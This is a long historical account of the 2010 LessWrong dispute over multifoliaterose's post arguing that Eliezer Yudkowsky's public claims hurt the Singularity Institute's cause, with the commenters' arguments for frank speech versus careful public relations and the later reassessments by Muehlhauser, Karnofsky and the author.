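# "Existential Risk and Public Relations": the 2010 LessWrong dispute over how the Singularity Institute presented itself

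## The Singularity Institute and LessWrong in August 2010

A user writing as multifoliaterose published *Existential Risk and Public Relations* in mid-August 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about human reasoning. The post was about the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) and the public remarks of its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. SIAI was a small Californian research charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

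"Existential Risk and Public Relations" argued that Yudkowsky put capable people off thinking about existential risk by making "uncredible" claims. These are claims that an audience does not believe and cannot check, whether or not they are true. The author therefore thought that donating to SIAI probably did the cause more harm than good, and that donors should withhold their money and pledge it to SIAI on condition that its staff took more care over what they said in public.

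Yudkowsky took part in the very long comment thread that followed. The author's next post about SIAI, *Other Existential Risks* (2010), came out on 17 August.

### Existential risk and Friendly AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The usual examples on LessWrong were nuclear war, engineered diseases, asteroid strikes and AI. People who gave money to reduce such risks mostly reasoned from expected value, which is the average of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In discussions that summer, one participant estimated that the universe could support about 10^50 future people. Another asked whether someone who devoted everything to the problem might lower the chance of catastrophe by 10^-18, a billionth of a billionth. Together, these figures give an expected gain of 10^32 lives, far more than a conventional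 charity could offer. The second commenter found this kind of argument worrisome and wondered whether expected value breaks down at such extremes. Multifoliaterose accepted that future people belong in the calculation, but considered it an open question whether giving to an existential-risk charity was the best way to act on that.

SIAI was particularly concerned with AI. A machine able to improve its own design might get better at improving itself with each round and eventually far surpass human ability. LessWrong users called this an intelligence explosion, or "FOOM". SIAI used the term "Friendly AI" for a highly capable AI designed to have goals that are good for humanity. Its supporters thought an unfriendly AI was much more likely if nobody took special care. One of them compared the odds of getting a Friendly AI without such care to the odds of randomly chosen matter forming a laptop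 instead of a useless clump.

A commenter on *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, a 2010 post by the LessWrong user Roko, summarised the approach SIAI had in mind for building a Friendly AI. Researchers would first work out the utility function, or ranking of outcomes, that human decisions imply. They would then work out what that function would become if people could reflect on it and idealise it, and build a self-improving AI that pursued the idealised version. Nobody knew how to do any of this. A critic in the same thread borrowed a phrase from the mathematician Richard Hamming, "we do not have an attack", and said that throwing money and people at the problem was premature.

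### The institute

SIAI was about ten years old. According to another commenter under Roko's post, it began with a plan to build a general AI through a big concerted effort, before Yudkowsky had seen why the machine's goals would matter so much. He later failed to interest enough qualified researchers in Friendly AI and turned to blogging to explain the problem. By 2010 the institute's work had spread well beyond technical research. In *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, another post in the series on SIAI, multifoliaterose listed three activities whose value was in question: promoting research on Friendly AI, working against unsafe AI, and encouraging rational thought. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a representative of the institute, by then called MIRI, similarly recalled that strategic research, community-building and rationality training had occupied it for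 most of its history.

SIAI had a tiny budget. Its staff told GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, that total expenses were around $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, the president, Michael Vassar, $60,000, the chief operating officer around $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. A programme for visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month, more than a third of the budget. Fellows got room and board, and some also got a stipend of $1,500 a month. The institute, since renamed, spent $6.51 million in 2024, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

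A LessWrong user with no ties to the institute examined its tax filings in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) and found that the technology investor Peter Thiel and several other large donors supplied most of its revenue. According to a comment on that post, by 2011 the board consisted of three major recent donors together with Vassar and Yudkowsky. Still, small donors mattered more than they would have at a bigger charity. One supporter, who claimed to be "only upper middle class", had covered more than 3 percent of a year's operating costs, and ten such donors would have covered nearly a third. A call to withhold donations, made on a blog that such people read, therefore threatened SIAI's income, though perhaps not its survival while Thiel and the other large donors kept giving.

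Outsiders often took Yudkowsky to be the head of SIAI, but in a LessWrong comment just before the post appeared he wrote, "Michael Vassar is leading. I'm writing a book." The book was to be about rationality. After it, he planned to spend a year learning mathematics and then return to Friendly AI research, "hopefully forever". He said he led on questions such as the form of an AI's goal system, but not on hiring. The complaint multifoliaterose made was about what Yudkowsky said, but Vassar was the person who could set a policy for the staff.

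The critic who had quoted Hamming under Roko's post went through SIAI's list of publications and, apart from Yudkowsky's writings, found one item of moderate interest, a paper by Peter de Blanc on whether expected-utility calculations converge. Some of SIAI's research was secret. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was much friendlier to SIAI, but he told GiveWell in 2011 that its most important contribution "by far" was to have pointed out the problem of Friendly AI in the first place. He said he had only limited knowledge of the research. The two accounts roughly agree that SIAI's main achievement so far was drawing attention to a problem. If that is right, the impression it made on people was a large part of its work.

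The Singularity Summit was the most visible part of that effort. SIAI ran this conference each year, at a slight profit, for researchers, investors and enthusiasts interested in the "Singularity", a loose name for the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence transforms the world. The Summit could win over serious people such as the philosopher David Chalmers, who began to speak and write about the intelligence explosion after an invitation to the 2009 event. The 2010 Summit fell in the same week as multifoliaterose's post, and one commenter said SIAI's staff had not replied at first because they were all busy running it. The commenter found it "either very ironic or very Machiavellian" to attack the institute's public relations in the one week when everybody there was doing public relations.

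### The Oxford alternative

A donor who worried about existential risk but disliked SIAI's manner could consider the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which studied many of the same questions. Under Roko's post, the same critic asked "Why build SIAI?" and why Yudkowsky had not worked in academia, like Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote about machine intelligence.

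Another commenter answered that the two institutes were less different than they looked. FHI also relied mostly on donations, mainly from one benefactor, James Martin, and those donations let it study what it thought important rather than follow trends in grant funding. A university position brought status and access to grant money, which the commenter called very substantial advantages, but it also required teaching and years of research chosen to win tenure. Philosophers had accepted Bostrom's work on anthropic reasoning (how to draw conclusions from the fact that one exists to observe anything), but his writing on superintelligence was a poor career move by the standards of the field. Economists likewise did not take Hanson's papers on machine intelligence seriously as career-advancing work.

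Even people who gave to SIAI thought highly of FHI. The supporter who had paid 3 percent of SIAI's costs complained that nobody else cared about the big picture except Bostrom and FHI, and said that a judgment by FHI against SIAI might be a reason to reconsider. This donor still gave to SIAI because FHI seemed more like a theoretical study group than an organization that would act. In an exchange before the post, its author, multifoliaterose, had put the expected value of funding either institute near zero, but called that belief unstable, and had rated SIAI below charities that improve health in poor countries.

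### LessWrong

LessWrong had grown out of Overcoming Bias, a blog on which Yudkowsky and Hanson both wrote. The core of LessWrong was several hundred essays by Yudkowsky, known as the Sequences, on cognitive bias, probability, quantum mechanics, AI and much else. The site's stated aim, in its header, was to refine "the art of human rationality". Readers voted each post and comment up or down, and everyone could see the total, called karma.

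The blog and the charity shared a founder, a good part of their audience and some of their money. Posts on LessWrong directed volunteers to SIAI, readers joined its fellows programme, and many people became interested in AI after reading the essays on reasoning. Some regulars disliked the mixture of rationality and AI. One complained in the thread under multifoliaterose's post that too much of the newer material dealt with AI, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of later revival) and similar subjects, and too little with rationality.

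People on LessWrong were already upset that August. Yudkowsky had recently deleted a post by Roko, who then deleted his other posts and left the site. Several people who commented on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* were thinking about this episode at least as much as about the post itself.

### How the post came about

According to the post, multifoliaterose was a graduate student in pure mathematics, and had recently claimed on LessWrong that many people would be happier if they gave more to charity, or gave more effectively. Roko wrote *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* partly to rebut this, arguing that friends and partners punish a person who gives seriously to strange causes. Multifoliaterose replied that the strangeness was the problem, and one reason to doubt that SIAI was a good place to give. Multifoliaterose added that existential-risk charities needed researchers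 and donors, who would come only if public interest grew, and that SIAI might be lowering the prestige of the subject.

In July the author raised the matter again with Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor. The author said that most people they had met outside LessWrong who knew of SIAI thought it was full of crazy people, and that some of these critics had doctorates in the sciences from leading universities. Nesov doubted that SIAI had brought this on itself. He said the same people would have called Friendly AI crazy fifteen years earlier, with no institute attached to it, and that anyone who blamed SIAI needed to point to specific actions. The author had some in mind but preferred to raise them with SIAI before discussing them in public, as Nesov also advised.

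The author then corresponded with Vassar, but they did not settle anything. As the author understood him, Vassar thought that anyone who could be put off by remarks like Yudkowsky's was too irrational to be worth recruiting. The author found this unconvincing but acknowledged that it might be a misunderstanding, and invited Vassar to state his position publicly. The post gives only the author's summary of the correspondence.

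Shortly before the Summit, another critic, a German user called XiXiDu, had posted *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* on the front of the site, where it drew more than 500 comments. XiXiDu could follow many of the individual arguments but had no way to judge the whole, which looked like a "castle in the air" because its estimates supported one another without outside data or peer review. XiXiDu argued that an idea could be perfectly consistent and still be fiction. XiXiDu also asked whether it was everyone against Yudkowsky, and why other people who knew the subject were not raising the alarm, naming Hanson, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the novelist Vernor Vinge and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

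Yudkowsky replied at some length while preparing for the Summit. He wrote that XiXiDu had not read enough of the key material to judge and should start with Yudkowsky's published debate with Hanson on the intelligence explosion. He also argued that uncertainty was no excuse for suspending judgment, since a doubtful claim can be included in the calculation at a lower probability. On peer review, he asked why scientists would work through very long arguments when they would gain no prestige from it. That last reply has some merit as an account of scientists' incentives, but it did not provide the outside check that XiXiDu had asked for in the post.

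Multifoliaterose also joined this thread, and wrote that SIAI was probably increasing existential risk by accident. Carl Shulman, a researcher at SIAI, agreed that "poisoning the meme", or giving existential risk a bad name, was a real danger, but he thought SIAI's effect on the subject's reputation had been mixed and was now positive on balance. XiXiDu had asked whether SIAI's claims were true, while Shulman and multifoliaterose disagreed about how the claims affected people who heard them. Multifoliaterose took up that disagreement within days in *Existential Risk and Public Relations*.

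## The case that unbelievable claims harm the cause

LessWrong regulars often complained that governments and universities ignored existential risk out of short-sightedness. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, multifoliaterose mostly agreed, but thought some advocates were making things worse. Talking about a neglected danger gets people to think about it only if they find the speaker credible.

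### The argument in steps

1. A listener who disbelieves one of a speaker's claims thinks less of the speaker's other claims and causes too.
2. The listener reacts more strongly if the claim looks like a bid for status.
3. Other people, who may never have heard the claim, then avoid the subject because they don't want to look like the sort of person who believes such things.
4. Fewer capable people work on existential risk, so the speaker has made a catastrophe more likely. This holds even if the claim was true, because the audience had no way to check it.

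"Existential Risk and Public Relations" begins its argument with a comparison from Yvain, a popular essayist on LessWrong, who had likened the brain to the site's voting system. Someone with a cat allergy votes "cats" down a few points, and someone who enjoys a witty remark by Richard Dawkins votes "atheism" up. In the same half-conscious way, someone who hears an absurd claim from an advocate of reducing existential risk votes down the whole cause.

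The second step drew on another Yvain essay, about why people hold conspiracy theories that make most of society think they are crazy. Yvain's answer was that people want to believe they have high status, and someone who thinks they have seen through the official story of September 11 can feel superior to a complacent world. The author thought listeners were quick to suspect this motive. The main example was Yudkowsky's remark about who could replace him if a meteorite hit him, which many people would hear as a claim of unique importance.

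The passages from Yvain are analogies, and the post cites no experiment or survey for any of the four steps. Its evidence about Yudkowsky in particular is an informal observation. The author had met many smart people in graduate school, and most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible. The author then inferred that these people were less inclined to think about existential risk than before they had heard of him. That is harder to know, since most mathematicians who have never heard of Yudkowsky aren't working on existential risk either.

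In the comments, multifoliaterose, the post's author, wrote that Yudkowsky's outlandish claims had delayed their own serious thinking about the subject. This is direct testimony for the first step of the argument, though it comes from someone who was eventually won over.

The post gives no evidence for the third step, but a commenter who loved Yudkowsky's writing gave some. The commenter felt an urge to keep their distance from him when talking to anyone whose respect mattered, and felt that defending SIAI's ideas hurt them socially. But they blamed this mostly on what Yudkowsky said, not how he said it, and thought he would be criticized nearly as much if he were always dignified and measured. Another reader had seen people ridicule him online, but attributed it to his lack of a doctorate and the strangeness of cryonics and AI. If these two were right, the damage was real, but SIAI could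 not have prevented much of it by choosing its words better.

One reader asked how common the bad reactions were, and pointed out that the video containing the meteorite remark had only about 500 views, probably mostly from LessWrong readers. The author conceded this, but said the remark was a very concrete example and that milder ones had reached more people. The author had not come across hatred of Yudkowsky but had regularly seen people ridicule him, and some of them thought worrying about AI was equally ridiculous. Another commenter thought ridicule was worse than hatred, since people at least engage with what they hate. Asked for more examples of claims by SIAI staff that people found unbelievable, the author could think of only two main public ones, the meteorite remark and the prediction of human-level AI within a century, and would not repeat others from private correspondence with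 Vassar without his permission.

At the end of the post, its author called Yudkowsky admirable and thought he had probably missed the problem through social naivety, citing a poll that suggested traits of Asperger's syndrome were unusually common among LessWrong users. A poll of a website's users is poor evidence about its founder, and speculation of this kind was an odd choice for a post about public relations.

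### The two conclusions about donations

The author concluded that donating to SIAI probably did net harm, but accepted that reasonable people could disagree and cited Shulman, who thought the net effect was good. The author also favoured conditional funding, and meant this conclusion to hold even if Shulman was right. In that case an ordinary donation would do some good, but a pledge that depended on more careful public statements would do more.

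Establishing net harm would have required weighing the people Yudkowsky put off against the people he drew in, then adding the value of SIAI's other work, and nobody tried to do this. When several commenters said his essays had interested them in the subject, the post's author replied that the claim was only about Yudkowsky's average effect. A newcomer argued that, for fundraising, someone who thinks you are nuts is no worse than someone who has never heard of you, so an organization might benefit from dividing opinion. Another reader liked the post but would not go as far as claiming net harm, and thought the author underestimated how much influence money can buy.

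Conditional funding doesn't need that calculation, but the donor gives up whatever good the money would do now for a chance that SIAI changes its behaviour. This could be worthwhile because a change in policy would affect everything SIAI said in public, not just what one donor paid for. However, SIAI has to believe that the money will arrive if it complies, and one commenter noted that the advice only made sense for people who were already donating.

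The author was not offering this deal personally. When a commenter asked, "Will you do this?", multifoliaterose replied that more care over public claims would not be enough. SIAI would also have to publish detailed plans, answer criticism in public and seek outside feedback, much as GiveWell did. In another comment, the author said SIAI as it stood would not be worth funding even if it had no public relations problem. So the post recommended terms to other donors while its author wanted stricter ones, which gave SIAI less reason to take the offer seriously.

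### Support from other readers

The strongest endorsement came from a self-described newcomer who called the post's main point "if anything, an understatement", though without fully endorsing any of its specific complaints. This person liked contrarian ideas, did not much trust academic respectability, and already took technological risks more seriously after reading Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson. Such a reader should have been easy to recruit, but kept seeing what looked like signs of crackpottery. The newcomer thought the worst example was the deletion of Roko's post, calling the episode an extreme public relations disaster. An outsider who read about it, the newcomer said, would be irrational *not* to suspect a cult, unless they also saw a great deal of the site's best material. Roko's departure was also a loss, because he was one of the few people there who could write for outsiders.

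Another user agreed completely and said the affair had significantly lowered their estimate of SIAI's chances of success. A third, whose own post had also been deleted after it came too close to the forbidden topic, still did not understand why. This user thought that driving such people away was a net loss if LessWrong wanted to avoid looking like a cult.

Commenters also argued about whether LessWrong was a cult. One applied two published checklists of cult features and concluded from both that it was a likely cult, while another applied the same lists and concluded that it probably wasn't. A third, who ran a professional team for the card game Magic: The Gathering, found that the team met most of the criteria too. The checklists were evidently too loose to settle the question, but an outsider with a bad first impression would be unlikely to investigate far enough to learn that.

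One defender of SIAI agreed that Yudkowsky could have handled the deletion better but doubted that anyone at the Singularity Summit, apart from regular LessWrong readers, had heard of it. This was probably true in August 2010, but the episode later became one of the best-known stories about LessWrong, and Slate published an article about it in 2014.

One commenter said that organizations depend partly on their reputation, so a rational donor should be wary of one that handles it badly. In reply, someone cited the computer pioneer Doug Engelbart to show that an organization can fail at public relations and still achieve a lot. Engelbart neglected public relations and had to close his laboratory, but most of his young researchers moved to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where they continued the work that inspired the Macintosh. However, Engelbart's ideas survived through people he had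 already trained, whereas multifoliaterose was worried about people who would never join.

SarahC, whom SIAI had not convinced, agreed that it had a public relations problem but thought the problem had a deeper cause. She knew of no reliable way to predict which technologies people would develop, and wanted to see SIAI's method and whether it had worked before. She also thought that an organization worried about AI should be in close touch with AI researchers in computer science departments. In her view, people who study epidemics have better public relations "by necessity", because they have to get through peer review and win government grants, so their ideas have already survived serious criticism.

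Supporters of SIAI answered both points. They said its case did not depend on one detailed forecast, since many different technologies would be dangerous in the hands of something much smarter than people. One also argued that people could learn the relevant mathematics from books without phoning the researchers. These replies address whether SIAI could be right without outside scrutiny, but SarahC was also asking why outsiders should believe it, and a reading list does little to answer that. The post's author said they agreed with her completely and had written about public relations to make the post relevant to readers who had more confidence in SIAI's claims.

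XiXiDu tried to supply the missing evidence by posting a handful of hostile remarks about Yudkowsky, some of them from private emails. XiXiDu had collected them over the previous few weeks from people who, XiXiDu said, all worked directly on reducing existential risk. One objector replied that anybody sufficiently well known attracts negative reactions, so a list of them shows very little. The objector wanted to know what percentage of people in some group reacted badly, and why, rather than see quotations "filtered (in unknown way)". Another commenter answered that the remarks would count for more if they came from a representative group of people who had come across Yudkowsky, but nobody showed that they came from such a group.

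Some of the remarks were also wrong. One was apparently that Yudkowsky had never written a computer program. In what was evidently his own reply, Yudkowsky called this "utterly false" and said he had written his first at the age of five or six. XiXiDu then warned that some of the people quoted might have been dishonest or ill-informed. A commenter drew the useful lesson that someone who is disliked because of false information can't fix the problem simply by behaving differently. Yudkowsky's reputation may still have been bad, but the errors make it less clear that his own statements had damaged it, which is what the post needed to show.

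Within days, the post was on the first page of Google's results for "existential risk". A critic complained that newcomers to the subject would find infighting and an attack on SIAI. The author was perplexed by the ranking and agreed that the post should not be among the first things they saw, but still thought it did more good than harm.

### What SIAI was supposed to do differently

Many readers took the author to be asking SIAI's staff to hide their beliefs. When one of them said this seemed to conflict with the author's calls for transparency, the author explained that staff "should not express controversial views without substantiating them with abundant evidence". If SIAI published compelling evidence that Yudkowsky's work was worth more to humanity than almost anyone else's, the meteorite remark would be appropriate.

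This would require SIAI to do more work before speaking, rather than to stay silent, and it is close to what SarahC wanted. But multifoliaterose did not stick to it consistently. Elsewhere in the thread, multifoliaterose was willing to put pressure on Yudkowsky to stop making such claims in public even if he sincerely believed them, and noted that revealing some things only when asked was standard practice in public relations. In practice, a rule against stating controversial views without abundant evidence would have kept SIAI quiet about a good deal for years, since its subject was a technology that did not exist yet.

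The author also suggested a milder remedy: Yudkowsky could introduce his stranger conclusions by acknowledging how odd they sounded. Another user thought such disclaimers rarely helped and preferred speakers to show that they too had found the conclusion hard to believe. The two more or less agreed that a speaker could say it took a long time to come to terms with the idea. Vladimir Nesov objected to any adjustment of this sort, arguing that changing how confident you appear amounts to lying. The author replied six weeks later in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* (2010) that a speaker who gives the reasons before the conclusion sounds less confident than one who does the reverse, but has not lied. That seems right, but it wouldn't help with a short remark in a video.

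### The critics' case after August 2010

On 21 August, multifoliaterose published *Transparency and Accountability* (2010), which shifted the criticism from SIAI's public statements to its openness. The author argued that charities can easily fool themselves about how much good they do, but find it harder to fool outsiders who can inspect their work. The post therefore recommended that SIAI let outsiders see more, starting with a public list of its mistakes like the one GiveWell kept. It also advised people worried about existential risk to save their donations in a fund set aside for charity until a more open organization emerged.

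The first version of the post also recommended two charities that improve health in poor countries, VillageReach and Stop TB, to donors whose main concern was the far future. Shulman found this baffling. He argued that if SIAI was doing harm, that was only a reason not to fund it, and such donors could still give to FHI or make their donations conditional on SIAI becoming more open. The author accepted this and removed the recommendation. Yvain complained that the only concrete improvement the post suggested was publishing a list of mistakes, which almost no other charity did. He added that SIAI could not measure how much safer it had made the world, any more than the Manhattan Project could have measured its progress in "cities destroyed per year".

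Yudkowsky wrote that he had difficulty taking part of the post seriously, and accused its author of being ready to demand slightly more openness than whatever SIAI achieved. Jordan, a monthly donor, replied that this comment had done more than anything else to make them consider stopping their donations. Yudkowsky then said that the argument made him tired, that people were holding him to an impossible standard, and that anyone who thought SIAI needed an amazing public relations person should give it the money to hire one. Another reader said that this second comment had raised their confidence in SIAI more than anything else in the recent discussion.

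Jordan's reaction is some of the best evidence in the dispute that Yudkowsky's manner could cost SIAI money, because it came firsthand from a donor. But Jordan was put off by a dismissive reply to a critic, not by an unbelievable claim, so the reaction supports a general worry about public relations more than it supports the four steps.

The author also promised to give SIAI $2,000 in a year if GiveWell had by then awarded it two stars as a charity for donors interested in existential risk. Someone replying on SIAI's behalf welcomed the offer and said that Vassar and Anna Salamon had already been in touch with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. However, neither GiveWell nor SIAI knew how to evaluate work on existential risk objectively. The author agreed to consider other criteria if GiveWell decided not to endorse existential risk charities at all.

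By 1 October multifoliaterose had talked at length with Shulman and learned that the August posts rested on "crucial misconceptions" about SIAI. Some SIAI activities previously unknown to the author now seemed to have significant positive value, and some of its policies looked better than before. *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* lists eight mistakes, including starting during the Summit, criticising without any praise, getting personal, and not showing the drafts to an SIAI supporter first. The author still thought some of SIAI's work was harmful, but readers had taken criticism of part of that work as hostility to all of it, and so had discounted what the author said. The first post had warned SIAI about much the same reaction. Years later, multifoliaterose recalled that people on LessWrong had repeatedly mistaken attempts to be helpful for smug claims of moral superiority.

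In January 2012 SIAI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, took up part of the complaint in a LessWrong post called *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem*. He accepted that SIAI seemed too arrogant, and perhaps was, and asked readers for the worst examples and for advice. Muehlhauser could now set policy for the staff, and his position differed sharply from Vassar's reported view that anyone put off by such remarks was not worth recruiting.

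In May 2012, Karnofsky published a long critique of SIAI on LessWrong. When GiveWell wrote *Singularity Summit* (2010), two months before the dispute, it knew about the issue only from two blogs and a conversation with Vassar. By 2012 Karnofsky had studied SIAI's arguments in much more detail, and he recommended against donating. Much of the critique concerned the technical case for Friendly AI, but he also objected to weak public arguments, a lack of impressive endorsements, and a belief in SIAI's superior rationality that its achievements did not support. He thought it fair to compare SIAI with impressive organizations in general, not only others working on existential risk.

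Karnofsky and multifoliaterose made some of the same observations but drew different conclusions. In the 2010 post, multifoliaterose argued that SIAI's poor credibility was harmful because of its effect on other people, even if SIAI was right about everything. Karnofsky treated the lack of outside support as a reason to doubt that SIAI was right, or that it could do what it promised. His argument doesn't depend on guesses about how strangers react, and better public relations would not answer it.

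In a note added to the top of the original post in February 2014, multifoliaterose wrote that the post was based on "a somewhat unrepresentative picture of SIAI", that its concerns were legitimate but less important than the author had thought, and that they did not apply to MIRI at that time. The author did not retract the claim that listeners who disbelieve a speaker turn against the speaker's cause. But the advice to withhold donations had depended on judgments about how often SIAI's staff provoked that reaction and how much good the institute did otherwise, and the author no longer trusted the picture of SIAI behind those judgments.

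## The case for frank speech and a select audience

Yudkowsky's defenders in the comments on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* argued that SIAI would lose the people it most needed if he spoke more guardedly, or that the people he put off would not have helped much anyway. They seldom argued that his claims sounded normal.

### Sincerity

One of the best-liked comments came from someone who had watched Yudkowsky's video debates on the website Bloggingheads. This viewer used to hold their breath and wait for him to back-pedal whenever a question seemed impossible to answer directly without sounding nuts. Instead he answered with complete honesty, and the viewer thought he sounded very reasonable. If he had waffled, they would have felt "a bit sickened" and ignored the rest.

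The commenter thought that people easily notice when speakers don't believe what they are saying, and despise them for it. The commenter argued that the public tolerates politicians and lawyers only as a necessary evil, and didn't yet see people working on existential risk as necessary, so hypocrisy would drive away their sympathisers without attracting anyone new. SIAI should therefore make its beliefs more credible instead of hiding them. The commenter added that anyone who advocated public hypocrisy among its staff was working to disintegrate the organization, perhaps without meaning to. Yudkowsky agreed with that last point, writing that he was "so glad that someone notices and appreciates this".

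Another user objected that people say they hate politicians but vote for them anyway. When someone asked who else they could vote for, the user replied that this was the point. If candidates need money and advertising to get elected, and need a little hypocrisy to get those, then anyone who wants to win has to accept the hypocrisy. The user added, "And we do want to win, right?" The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a voter has to pick somebody on the ballot. A mathematician who dislikes SIAI can ignore existential risk altogether, but can just as easily ignore a sincere speaker who sounds crazy.

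Both treated guarded speech as hypocrisy, although a speaker can leave out a claim without saying anything false. One critic of the post questioned that distinction, asking whether SIAI should also make popular claims that are wrong if it should drop true ones to get a better hearing. Someone replied that false statements can backfire when people find out, so keeping quiet is safer. The post's author said only that speakers had to weigh honesty against public relations case by case.

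Jordan, the donor who would later object to Yudkowsky's manner, argued that SIAI could not start afresh because its old claims were still online. A newcomer who read the tame version first and the extreme version later might decide that SIAI was a cult refining its image. Even discussing in public how to tone things down could look manipulative. Jordan was not sure that scaling back would do harm overall, and the post's author thought this problem would be smaller than the existing one. Another critic would not have given money to SIAI even if Yudkowsky stopped making grand claims, because he would presumably still believe them.

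*On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) used experiments to compare how people judge speakers who take different positions on lying. It found that people could penalise a speaker who said lying was sometimes acceptable more than one who said it was never acceptable and then lied. This counts against the claim that everybody despises hypocrisy and, to a lesser extent, against the case for careful wording, since the speaker with the nuanced position did worse. However, neither position on lying is hard to believe, so the result is weak evidence of how people react to a prediction that AI will kill everyone.

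### A few very good allies

Yudkowsky replied to the post that he would "rather have a few really good rationalists as allies" than many mediocre ones who thought the idea was cool and did nothing about it. He told readers to think of him as concerned with the top 5 percent, not the average case. He still cared how fast ideas spread, because that determined the size of the group from which the top 5 percent came.

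If Yudkowsky was right to aim at this group, the post was wrong to focus on his average effect on smart people, because a speaker can have a bad average effect and still win over the few who matter most. One supporter suggested that if Yudkowsky had spent less effort on rational argument, Peter Thiel might never have backed him. That may well be true, but the post did not criticize rational argument.

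Several readers replied that SIAI needed other people too. One asked how much of its money came from people Yudkowsky would consider mediocre rationalists. This reader expected to stay on his side even if he called people like them idiots, but doubted that such loyalty would be enough if SIAI ever needed a lot of money. Another reader brought up politicians, few of whom were likely to meet his standard. Someone, evidently Yudkowsky, replied that good policy from Congress would vastly exceed anything it had done before. He cited its reaction to "terror markets", a Pentagon plan to let traders bet on political events, which collapsed in 2003 after senators denounced it. He expected to have little effect on legislators.

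Someone else thought the strangeness of the subject might even help in politics, because neither party had a position on it. Advocates could then push policy in a direction that neither side was resisting, which Robin Hanson called pulling the rope sideways. But a reader worried about nuclear war could not see how anyone in a democracy could disregard 95 percent of the population, since those people elect the president who controls the weapons.

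A newcomer asked why laypeople mattered, when a clique of computer and cognitive scientists would have to solve the problem. One commenter answered by listing funding agencies, legislators, technology companies, investors, military decision-makers and bright young people choosing careers. Companies, investors and governments do now make many of the decisions about how AI is built and used, and they were not selected for being good rationalists.

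An argument about cryonics showed how one remark could attract some people and embarrass others. Yudkowsky had said that parents who don't sign their children up for cryonics are lousy parents. One reader who favoured cryonics expected somebody to quote this remark against them, and planned to answer that even Yudkowsky says stupid things sometimes. Another thought the remark followed trivially from Yudkowsky's beliefs, and enjoyed LessWrong partly because he was willing to state such conclusions openly. A third thought his writing on cryonics might bring him more highly rational colleagues but would probably make it harder to warn people on other AI projects, and that warning them would do more good. This is a serious problem for the select-audience strategy, because the people most likely to build a dangerous AI might not enjoy Yudkowsky's essays.

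Some readers wanted to divide the work between organizations. One suggested that people who wanted only the more palatable claims should find another organization to make them. Another recommended the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) to anyone whose priority was an academically respectable account of existential risk. This reader accepted that SIAI was more likely to be dismissed, but thought its approach was correct for those who considered Friendly AI by far the most important part of the problem. This division works only if the public distinguishes between the two organizations. If SIAI's statements turn listeners against the whole cause, as the post argued, they also hurt FHI.

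### Komponisto's testimony

The best testimony for Yudkowsky's approach came from komponisto, a regular LessWrong user who first heard of SIAI in late 2006 or early 2007, when the blog Overcoming Bias listed it as Yudkowsky's employer. Komponisto became interested in the subject entirely because of the quality of Yudkowsky's essays. Few of the ideas were original, but Yudkowsky explained them so clearly and systematically that he was obviously "somebody who knew how to think". After that, komponisto was willing to hear him out however outlandish he sounded, and could not understand why other smart people didn't just read the essays and become willing to listen too.

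The post's author again answered that the claim was about Yudkowsky's average effect. The author also defended the people who didn't listen, arguing that most people who make strange-sounding claims are not worth hearing and that someone too willing to listen can waste much of their life on UFO conspiracy theories. Komponisto replied that anyone capable of graduate work in mathematics should be able to tell Yudkowsky's writing from that of a UFO theorist.

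This is fair, but it applies only to readers who get to the essays. Another commenter noted that getting that far was a lot to ask of someone even moderately sceptical, and hoped that Yudkowsky's planned book would help. Komponisto had come across the essays before giving much thought to SIAI. Someone whose first contact was the meteorite remark had no such reason to be patient. Komponisto and the author's fellow students may therefore have reacted differently partly because of what they came across first. If so, SIAI could have gained something by changing what people saw first, without giving up any of its claims.

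A commenter also suggested that people like ideas better when they find them on their own. Someone who hears about existential risk from a friend has to admit that the friend got there first, and misses the chance to feel clever for discovering it. The commenter thought this loss of status might be worse for smart people, who believe they have most things figured out. If so, some of the resistance had little to do with Yudkowsky's manner.

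In the author's experience, most people of similar intelligence were much less open to strange ideas. Mathematics students could see that Yudkowsky was sophisticated but still dismissed him, and the author thought this was mainly because they conformed to the people around them. Such students might have made useful researchers. The author guessed that only the least conformist 1 percent of the population would currently take an interest in existential risk and that better public relations might raise this to 5 percent, but did not claim the figures were right. Komponisto agreed that there was a problem, but thought talk of human extinction would inevitably sound weird to conformists unless people in general became much saner.

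### Losing one audience to win another

Any change in tone would also affect the people SIAI already attracted. One commenter pointed out that a speaker who shapes a statement for one audience can drive away a more important one. If Yudkowsky had avoided every idea he couldn't prove to a typical smart person, some supporters might never have found SIAI, because those ideas were what interested them.

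The same commenter argued that because Yudkowsky was asking rationalists for donations, somebody was bound to ask him whether SIAI's work was worth more to humanity than what everyone else was doing. He could hardly refuse to answer on the grounds that he lacked enough evidence to convince a typical smart person.

The post's author agreed that winning one audience could mean losing another, but was fairly certain that SIAI was already losing the more important one. The author suggested that a charity, when asked directly, could make a strong case for donations without ranking itself above everyone else. For example, some politicians might do more good than any existential-risk researcher, while existential risk still had the greatest room for more funding. Yudkowsky could honestly tell a donor this, but it wouldn't help if the donor repeated the original question and Yudkowsky really thought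 the answer was yes.

Two readers raised more speculative side effects. One warned that if SIAI gained the standing multifoliaterose wanted for it, governments or paramilitary groups might see it as a threat and seize its work, so it was safer to look like an idealist who wrote fan fiction. Another joked that making the staff censor themselves could make them neurotic and less effective, and that readers should withhold karma from multifoliaterose until the undermining stopped.

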